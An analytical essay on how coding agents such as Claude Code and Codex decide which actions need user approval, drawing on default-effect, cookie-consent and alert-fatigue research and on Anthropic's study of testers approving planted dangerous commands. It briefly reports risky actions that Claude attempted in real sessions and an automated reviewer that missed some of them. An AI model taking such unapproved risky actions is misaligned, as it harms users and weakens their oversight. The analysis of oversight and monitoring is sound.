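| A procedure breaks down, or Fin cannot answer | No | The shop, while Intercom absorbs the cost of the failed attempt |
| The shopper confirms the answer or asks for nothing more | Yes | Intercom, for a case that no employee saw |
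| Fin decides whether a potential buyer meets the shop's criteria | Yes, whichever way it decides | Neither, since a fee applies with or without a salesperson |

The change removes Intercom's financial incentive to discourage planned handoffs. Under the old rule, Intercom earned a fee if a shop let Fin approve refunds alone, but not if an employee made the final decision. Now it charges in both cases. The shop still has a reason to remove the employee, because ten minutes of staff time at $24 an hour costs $4, about four times the handoff fee.

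The same instruction can be free or billed depending on where the shop writes it. A shop that wants a person to decide all refunds above $200 could put this in a general escalation rule and pay nothing. It could also write a procedure in which Fin asks for the order number and photographs before handing over, and pay $0.99 each time, or $297 a month for 300 such refunds. If an employee's time costs $24 an hour, the procedure is worth the fee when it saves the employee more than about two and a half minutes per refund. A shop that chose the general rule only to avoid the fee might leave its staff with less information to decide on.

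The old incentive remains for unplanned handoffs. Intercom earns a fee if the shopper accepts Fin's answer and nothing if the shopper asks for a person. It counts silence as acceptance, so it also earns the fee when a shopper gets a useless answer and gives up. Intercom therefore has a financial reason to have Fin try once more before handing over, though its billing rules don't show that it does so. The shop saves a fee on each of these handoffs but spends more on staff time. If a resolution also costs $0.99, a ten-minute conversation with an employee leaves the shop about $3 worse off, unless it prevents a larger loss such as a wrong refund or a lost customer. A vendor that charged a fixed price per conversation would earn the same whoever finished the case, but its customers would still have to pay their staff.

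## Default settings and the layout of choices

Prices matter only when someone is deciding whether to pay for a check. Often nobody decides, because the user keeps the setting the product came with. A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it, and every agent has one that determines which actions it takes without asking.

### Why people keep a default

Changing a setting takes effort, because the user has to find it and work out what the alternatives do. A default also looks like advice, since a developer may assume the vendor knows which setting suits most people. This effect is weaker among people who distrust the vendor.

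Other people don't stop to think about the choice. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White et al. (2021) ran four experiments that varied how long people had to decide. Preselecting the desired option helped when time was short and made little or no difference when people had longer. Someone who opens a coding agent to fix a bug before lunch is probably more like the hurried group.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people. In each comparison, one group got an option unless they opted out, and the other got it only if they opted in. The opt-out groups chose the option more, by 0.68 standard deviations on average. For yes-or-no choices, the gap was about 27 percentage points. But results varied widely: 46 comparisons showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect,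 and two showed the opposite effect.

To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how far each study's default looked like a recommendation, looked like the status quo, or saved people effort. Defaults that looked like a recommendation or the status quo had larger effects. Saving effort made no detectable difference, although it is the most obvious explanation. They point out that few of the studies made opting out much harder or easier, so an effect would have been difficult to detect. Governments do change how hard it is to opt out. Chile used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

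### How far to trust the average

A default is one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their prices the same. In 2022, researchers disputed whether nudges work at all. A large meta-analysis had put their average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many disappointing results went unpublished, and found a corrected average of 0.04. A second team got -0.01 with a different correction, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

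Defaults hold up better than most nudges after correction. They belong to a category that the meta-analysis called "structure", where correction lowered the estimated effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. Maier and colleagues called the evidence in this category undecided. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the effect was 0.23, and the data were about three times as likely if structure nudges had some effect as if they had none. An effect of 0.12 would shift an evenly split choice by about 6 percentage points, and 0.23 would shift it by about 11.

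The blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different studies means little, corrected or not. Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, a reply on behalf of Maier and colleagues, accepted that the variation mattered. They had also written in their original letter that some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't.

Jachimowicz and colleagues also ran a test for missing studies, which suggested that eight were missing and that including them would raise the average to 0.80. But they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The true average for defaults may well be lower than 0.68. For agents, large field experiments on a similar kind of choice are more useful.

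### What consent dialogs show

Websites use cookie notices to ask visitors to agree to tracking. Like permission prompts, these notices interrupt what people came to do, and most people want to get rid of them.

In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to agree. People were more likely to agree blindly when the dialog looked like a software licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell think years of licence agreements had taught users to click "accept" on any dialog that looked like one.

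*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site over about four months. One of its three experiments, with 36,530 visitors, varied the number of choices and whether the notice steered people towards accepting. When nothing was preselected, fewer than 0.1% of visitors allowed cookies for every purpose. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) cites the experiment's acceptance rates as 0.16% without preselection and 83.55% with it. The two low figures may count different groups of visitors, but both show that almost nobody ticked all the boxes when none were preselected.

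That gap is far larger than 27 points, and it probably overstates how many people changed their minds. With the boxes already ticked, pressing the button to dismiss the notice counts as agreeing to everything. Utz and colleagues concluded that opt-out notices were unlikely to record a meaningful choice. They also found that people responded most to notices at the bottom left of the screen, mainly because those covered content they wanted to see.

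Nouwens and colleagues tested what happens when refusing consent takes an extra step. They built a browser plugin that added consent notices to web pages, and tried eight designs on 40 participants. Removing the opt-out button from the notice's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on a later page. Putting more detailed controls on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice blocked the web page made no difference. The sample was small, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the experiment varied the effort of refusing, which the studies in the meta-analysis rarely did.

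A prominent button can also leave people unsure of what they agreed to. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) reports an experiment with 150 university students in two countries. A highlighted "select all" button led students to consent to cookies for more purposes and made them worse at recalling what they had accepted.

### When regulators treat layout as part of the choice

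The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts some of these designs. It does not accept pre-ticked boxes as consent, and it requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. But of the 680 British sites whose consent notices Nouwens and colleagues examined, 56% used pre-ticked options, and only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers drew from the law.

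In January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because their sites let visitors accept cookies with one click but made them click several times to refuse. It gave the companies three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. In September 2025, it fined the clothing retailer Shein €150 million, partly because its site kept placing cookies after visitors had clicked "refuse all".

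The European Commission proposed EU-wide rules in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Sites would have to let people refuse with a single click, and could not ask again for the same purpose for six months after a refusal. Browsers would also be able to send a person's choice to sites automatically. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it becomes law.

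These rules cover personal data and don't set a coding agent's defaults, but they offer a useful test for those defaults, which is whether the cautious choice takes as few clicks as the permissive one. A permission prompt with a "don't ask again" button fails this test because the user can grant lasting permission in the prompt, but has to go into the settings to revoke it or to permanently forbid that kind of command.

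### What agents do unless told otherwise

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies mainly on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default depends on whether the project folder is under version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. For a version-controlled folder, Codex recommends a preset that lets it edit files and run commands inside the folder without asking. Otherwise, it recommends starting in read-only mode.

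| Product and setting | What runs without asking the user | When the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode (the old default) | Little beyond reading files | Before every file write and shell command |
| Claude Code, auto mode (the default on most plans) | Whatever the automated reviewer approves | When the agent asks for the go-ahead after a block, or after repeated blocks |
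| Codex, version-controlled folder | Edits and commands inside the folder, with the network off | Before edits elsewhere, network access, or app actions labelled destructive |
| Codex, other folders | Reading files | Before edits, commands or network access |

In the online shop example, Codex would add the phone number field and run the tests without asking for approval. It would have to ask before running a command that reached the live customer database over the network. If the database were a file in the project folder, Codex would make the same change without asking. Users can hand these approvals to an automated reviewer, but OpenAI's default setting sends them to the user.

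Other products require confirmation for different sets of actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, lists three developer tools that required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four agents that operate a web browser asked for confirmation only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, launched in June 2025 with prompts before file edits and shell commands. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which launched a month later and can use a browser, asked for approval before purchases and other consequential actions.

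### How Claude Code changed its default

Before August 2026, Claude Code started in Manual mode unless someone changed the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated reviewer in March, called this "a safe default" but conceded that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Auto mode was then an optional preview. To turn it on, terminal users had to start the program with an extra command and then switch modes with a keyboard shortcut, while VS Code and desktop app users had to enable it in the settings before they could select it. Anthropic advised using it in isolated environments.

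On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions would start in auto mode from August 14. It cited its own tests, in which the automated reviewer caught more dangerous commands than people did. What happened to each user depended on their plan and on whether anyone had already chosen a setting:

| User | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra or Team, no default set | A notice in the product, then new sessions in auto mode |
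| Same plans, own default set | No automatic switch, but possibly a one-time question about switching |
| Team, default set by an administrator | No change |
| Enterprise, the API and cloud platforms | Auto mode stayed optional |

Users who had never changed the setting were therefore moved to auto mode. In March, users had to take extra steps to get automated review, but from August they had to press a shortcut or use a menu to get the prompts back. Anthropic also explicitly endorsed the new default by stating that auto mode was safer for most users, and the meta-analysis associates such endorsements with larger effects. No figure found so far shows how many users went back to Manual mode.

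On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. This extended the change to people who may never have used a coding agent. Developers can read a shell command if they choose to, but a person who uses Claude for email or documents may know less about what a permission setting covers, and so have more reason to accept the vendor's choice.

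### Why so many users left the strict setting

Defaults are not always as sticky as the averages suggest. Many Claude Code users, for example, stopped approving every command. As of June 2026, when Claude Code still asked for permission by default, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active terminal users had written a standing rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

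Many of the standing rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A rule allowing any Python program, for example, lets the agent do nearly anything Python can do, including deleting files. Anthropic doesn't make clear what group these percentages describe. If it is all active users, 48% of active terminal users had almost eliminated the prompt for shell commands. If it is only those with rules, about 24% had.

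Keeping Claude Code's old, strict default took more work than switching away from it. A person who accepts pre-ticked cookie boxes never has to deal with them again on that site, but a person who kept this default had to answer another prompt a few minutes later. Each prompt also included an option to switch away from the default, so users who wanted to keep approving commands had to decline it repeatedly.

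Users have no such pressure to leave the new default, auto mode. They seldom see a prompt, so nothing regularly reminds them that another setting exists. They will probably stay in auto mode more than earlier users stayed in Manual mode, though nobody has published data to confirm this.

For some users, the change added a check. In Manual mode, a command covered by a broad rule ran without anyone looking at it. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so the automated reviewer examines those commands. Comparing auto mode with a person who reads every prompt therefore leaves out the many users who had already turned off most prompts.

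### Less oversight, or a different kind

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it next stops.

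Anthropic reads this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more sceptical, stressing that experienced users granted much more freedom without intervening much more often.

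In the typical session described by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each user message sets off about ten actions. At that rate, interrupting 9% of turns means interrupting about once every 110 actions. The rise from 5% to 9% adds one interruption per 250 actions, which is very little if interruptions have to replace approval of each action. But the interruption rate doesn't measure attention, because someone can watch closely and see no reason to step in.

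The reasons for interrupting also suggest that users were mostly directing the work. They interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons. Similarly, developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues stepped in more often over a misunderstood task than over a risky command.

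*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check, using almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of whom used Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, a rate that held steady over time, but they pushed back after about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written nearly all the code, so these users were hardly passive. As volunteers who knew their sessions would be public, they may have been more careful than most.

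Pushing back after an agent's turn works well for code, which the developer can still change, but it comes too late if a command has already deleted customer records. Developers also miss some faults in the code. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner over the finished code and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of it, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that weaker review caused the gap.

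Users who watch and step in also depend on the agent to stop when it is unsure, and the two datasets differ on how often it does. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats setting limits beforehand, monitoring during the work and auditing afterwards as separate practices, each necessary but limited. On that view, monitoring can't fully make up for dropping prior approval. The evidence supports Anthropic's reading fairly well for code quality but poorly for irreversible actions.

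The old default may also explain part of the pattern. Anthropic notes that Claude Code started everyone with manual approval, so new users approved actions partly because the default required it. Since August, new users on most plans have started with the freedom from manual approval that earlier users took up over hundreds of sessions, but without those users' experience of when to step in. The February figures can't show whether these new users will learn to interrupt.

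### Where the comparison with cookies breaks down

An agent's default applies to every action until someone changes it, whereas a cookie choice usually happens once per site and mostly affects the visitor's own privacy. Anthropic's figures of four turns per session and ten actions per turn put a typical session at about 40 actions. For a developer who runs five sessions each working day, one setting would govern about 1,000 actions a week. Among 100 such developers, a default that changed the setting of 6, the low estimate from the nudge dispute, would affect how the product handles about 6,000 actions a week. A mistake in one of those actions can also harm people who never chose the setting, such as the shop's customers.

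Repeated use could also weaken the default's influence. Visitors rarely find out what happened to their data, so they have little reason to revisit the choice, whereas a developer who uses the agent all week notices the setting's drawbacks. But interruptions are frequent and serious damage is rare, so someone who has dismissed 500 harmless prompts has learned a lot about how annoying prompts are and very little about how likely the next command is to delete a table. Such experience leads people to abandon a strict default much faster than a loose one.

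Developers who stay with auto mode still have an automated reviewer, and those who stay with Codex's preset have a sandbox, whereas a website visitor who clicks "accept all" has nothing else to limit the tracking. How much protection an inattentive developer loses therefore depends on how well those safeguards work.

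## How often the product asks

A strict default produces more permission prompts, and most of them are for harmless commands. Anthropic says developers using Claude Code were prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. People who answer that many prompts tend to stop reading them closely. This is called approval fatigue. In hospitals, where researchers have studied it for much longer, it is called alert fatigue. Both terms cover several causes of missed warnings, which call for different remedies.

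### Repetition, false alarms and rarity

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal, whether or not the signal is accurate. A developer who has seen the same approval box forty times today looks at it less closely the next time, even if some of the earlier boxes mattered. Taking a break or changing the box's appearance can restore some of the response.

People learn from false alarms that a signal means little. If a developer has seen a prompt before 500 commands and none of them did any damage, the developer can reasonably conclude that the prompt is unrelated to danger. Changing the prompt's colour won't change that conclusion, but removing the needless prompts might.

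When the thing people are looking for is almost never there, they give up sooner and miss it more often when it does appear, even if they take the signal seriously.

A harmless permission prompt contributes to all of these causes at once, because it is another repetition, another false alarm and another search that finds nothing. Researchers therefore can't easily separate the causes using data from coding agents, but they can at least partly separate them using studies of medical alerts, browser warnings and X-ray images.

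### What happens as medical alerts pile up

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override, or dismiss, most of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96% from earlier research. Many overrides are correct because the doctor has information about the patient that the software lacks.

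Ancker and colleagues wanted to know whether clinicians ignore alerts because they get too many uninformative ones or because each alert loses its effect over time. They used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician received 4,227 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

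Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per patient visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference. These comparisons are between clinicians, so they can't prove that extra reminders lowered acceptance, but the pattern remained after adjusting for how sick the patients were.

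To test whether alerts become less effective over time, the researchers followed six new reminders from the month they launched. If they did, acceptance would start high and then fall. This happened with only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because many had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

That is weak evidence against habituation. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already getting thousands of others, so they may have started ignoring all such reminders before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study that did find a decline. Doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

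Another reason for the overrides is probably that some clinicians were standing by a decision they had already made. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. A developer who approves the same test command for the tenth time is in a similar position, and a product would lose little if it stopped asking about that exact command.

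More recent reviews also find that heavy alerting does harm, though they examine the causes less carefully. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and four mixed. Staff complained most about alerts that were false or required no action, and some switched the alarms off.

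*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a study in which British hospital nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so harder shifts could explain both the alerts and the overrides. The review treats alert fatigue as a single phenomenon and cites Ancker and colleagues in support, but their 2017 paper tested two competing explanations and found evidence for only one.

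"Fatigue" may also be the wrong word when people have learned that alerts are not worth reading. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said the alerts in their records system were too poor for anyone to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### Which browser warnings people heed

Web browsers warn people about phishing sites, sites that spread malicious software (malware), and sites whose identity the browser can't confirm because of a faulty certificate. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what people did after 25.4 million such warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The share who clicked through to the site anyway varied tenfold:

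| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded the warning in five of these six cases, which is evidence against the idea that users ignore whatever gets in their way. In both browsers, people heeded malware and phishing warnings more often than certificate warnings. The list behind the malware and phishing warnings was almost never wrong, whereas certificate warnings often came from a badly configured but harmless site. This fits the false-alarm explanation, although a warning about malware may simply sound more frightening.

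The two certificate warnings covered the same kinds of fault, yet Chrome users clicked through more than twice as often. Akhawe and Felt think the design of the warning had a large effect, but they also found other explanations. One is that Chrome didn't let anyone past a certificate error on certain important sites, including Google and PayPal, so its figures leave out warnings that people might well have heeded. They estimate this could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point difference.

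Firefox also remembered exceptions by default, while Chrome didn't. Someone who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person would see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90%. Part of the gap may therefore come from counting repeat warnings. Chrome users also saw more warnings, which may have made them pay less attention to each.

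Extra clicks seem to explain little. Chrome users bypassed both the certificate warning and the malware warning more often than Firefox users did. Bypassing the certificate warning took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but bypassing the malware warning took two in Chrome and only one in Firefox.

Within Chrome, people responded fastest to the most common certificate error. It made up 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through 82% of the time, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18%, and people clicked through those warnings 57% of the time and took longer. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also point out that the common error appears on every visit to an affected site, while an expired certificate is a surprise on a site that used to work, so people could be reacting to what they know about the site.

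### Habituation in the brain and on the phone

Click data don't show whether people looked at a warning. Anderson, Kirwan, Jenkins and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used a brain scanner to measure this more directly. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning and kept falling. The first drop came far too early for anyone to have learned from experience that the warning was unreliable, so it is better evidence of habituation than the medical data.

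Vance, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment, in which people installing apps on their phones heeded permission warnings less as the weeks went by. In both experiments the decline was smaller when the warning's appearance kept changing.

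The recovery between days suggests that the timing of prompts matters as well as their number. Fifty prompts in one afternoon would probably dull a developer's attention more than ten a day for five days, even though the bill, the work and the number of decisions are the same.

### People miss what they rarely find

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for a target among other objects in pictures a little like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "nothing here" encourages people to stop a little earlier on the next picture, until they routinely stop too soon to find a target.

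Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They gave half of their 20 volunteers a key for reversing their previous answer. When targets appeared in 2% of pictures, volunteers without the key missed 31% of them, while those with it missed 10%, and rarity no longer had a clear effect for them.

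Permission prompts don't usually offer such a key. The agent runs the command as soon as the developer approves it, so noticing the mistake half a second later doesn't help. A few seconds to withdraw an approval might catch these slips. Making people wait before they answer seems to work less well, since Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list an enforced delay among the measures that failed to eliminate the problem.

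Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so a hasty keypress can't explain what they miss. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in a hospital's breast cancer screening service. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 with confirmed cancer and 50 without, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw contained cancer. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

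The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Cancer being rarer in the clinic was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. But people would probably be more careful with patients they believe are real, and the radiologists did worse with those.

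Lapses of attention also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a developer who has learned to watch for file deletions could still approve a command that uploads an access token if they have never seen an agent try it.

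These results suggest that asking less often may not be enough. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the product stops asking about 90% of the harmless ones while still asking about every harmful one. The developer now sees about a tenth as many prompts, with much less repetition and far fewer false alarms. But harmful commands still make up only about 1% of the prompts, and at that rate Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of targets. The product would have to stop asking about 99% of the harmless commands to raise the harmful share to one in 11, and about 99.9% to raise it to one in two.

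### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans, it published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study that contained none of their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

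Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the rest of the table follows:

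| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Having a tester check the commands that the automated reviewer allowed would have stopped only six more. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they tended to miss the same commands that the software missed.

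Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more earlier prompts, they stopped about 5%, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same throughout. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could the dozens of false alarms testers had seen by then, or the absence of any real danger. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures also compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning.

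Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. Even the early testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had stopped commands at the early testers' rate, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Most of the misses must have another explanation, such as habits the testers brought with them, trust in the test environment, or not understanding what the command would do.

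In the earlier database example, a $0.25 check paid off only if the detection rate was above 12.5%. At the testers' average rate, the check would avoid $0.27 of expected loss, only $0.02 more than it costs. At the late-session rate, it would lose money.

### How far the result carries over to real work

With more than a thousand testers, the margin of error is small, putting their detection rate between about 12% and 16%. It is less certain that developers doing their own work would behave the same way.

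People reviewing commands at work would probably do better than Anthropic's testers, who had nothing to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through browser warnings because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. If 46% of Anthropic's testers approved the command for those reasons and would all have refused it at work, the detection rate would be about 60%, more than four times the measured figure but still well below 89%. Interest in the task may matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) found that the rarity of targets has less effect on people who care about a search for its own sake, and paid testers working on someone else's code have little reason to care.

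Other features of the study would tend to make the testers catch more than real users do. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Each session also contained a dangerous command, whereas a real user might go for weeks without seeing one, and people get worse at spotting targets as the targets get rarer. The radiologists missed more cancers in their real jobs than in a study, so real stakes don't guarantee attention.

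Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which kept them from guessing the purpose of the study. Someone who catches one would presumably read the next few prompts more closely, so showing several would have produced a higher catch rate. It would also have shown whether a few careful people catch nearly all dangerous commands or everyone catches a small share. Anthropic's average of 13.6% is compatible with both, and the difference matters to a company deciding whose approval to rely on.

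The choice of clearly dangerous commands probably raised both scores. People would presumably miss subtler threats more often. The automated reviewer also had an easy test, since a command pasted in from outside has nothing to do with what the user asked for. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions at Anthropic.

Those real cases also suggest that users would have an advantage over the automated reviewer because they know what they agreed to. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The online shop's developer also knows whether the database in the command is the live one or a copy. A tester in an unfamiliar project lacks this knowledge, so the study probably understates what an attentive owner of the code could contribute.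 Anthropic conceded in the same article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Finally, Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and published the result when announcing the product change that the result supports. Any resulting bias would most likely make the testers look worse and the automated reviewer better. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous they looked on screen. Only a large bias could explain the whole 75-point gap, but a much smaller one could have lowered the testers' rate from, say, 30% to the reported 13.6%, and at 30% the $0.25 check would clearly be worthwhile.

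### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's other evidence is that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

When harmful commands are rare, the approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers read the prompts. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts are for harmful commands. A perfect reviewer would refuse only those ten and approve 99.9% of prompts, while someone who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%.

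Real users refuse about 300 prompts in 10,000. Only ten commands in this example are harmful, so users must refuse mostly for other reasons, perhaps because the agent is about to edit the wrong file. The 300 refusals might include all ten harmful commands or none of them.

An approval rate becomes informative once someone knows what share of the commands were harmful. If an audit found that 5% were harmful, users who refused only 3% of prompts must have approved at least two of every five harmful commands. Nothing suggests that as many as 5% of the commands coding agents propose are harmful.

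Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more carefully. They may well do so, but the rejection rates could differ this much even if users read both with equal care. A plan contains many choices that a developer could dislike, and rejecting it is the normal way to ask for changes, whereas a command to run the tests contains little to object to.

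Changes in the approval rate over time are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's earlier article on auto mode reported a 93% approval rate. Users might have become less attentive since then, or newer models might propose fewer commands worth refusing. Doctors' 96% override rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the alerts were right, since overriding a wrong alert is sensible.

### Measuring the detection rate directly

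To find out whether people really check commands, researchers need to know which commands were harmful and how many of those the user stopped. Harmful commands are too rare to wait for, so researchers have to plant them, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Anthropic's swapped prompts show that this can be safe, because the text on the screen can describe a command that the agent never runs. This test still needs to be done in people's ordinary work, with their consent, where they have something to lose and know their own code.

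A useful test would also count refusals of harmless commands, because someone who refuses everything has a detection rate of 100% but gets no work done. Evans and colleagues reported both kinds of error. The radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy planted cases in the clinic and 27% in the later session. Anthropic's announcement gives no such figure for its testers, so it is hard to say how much of their 13.6% came from recognizing harmful commands and how much from occasionally refusing commands of any kind.

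Airports already use a system of this kind. Becker and colleagues describe software that projects a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and immediately notifies screeners if they spot it. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take extra training.

The planted targets may themselves improve detection. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 50 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of pictures. They found more of the real targets when the researchers mixed in extra pictures that all contained a T and pointed out the T afterwards. Later experiments suggested that the extra pictures worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets that looked similar to the planted ones. Planting fake file deletions might therefore do little to help a developer notice a leaked password.

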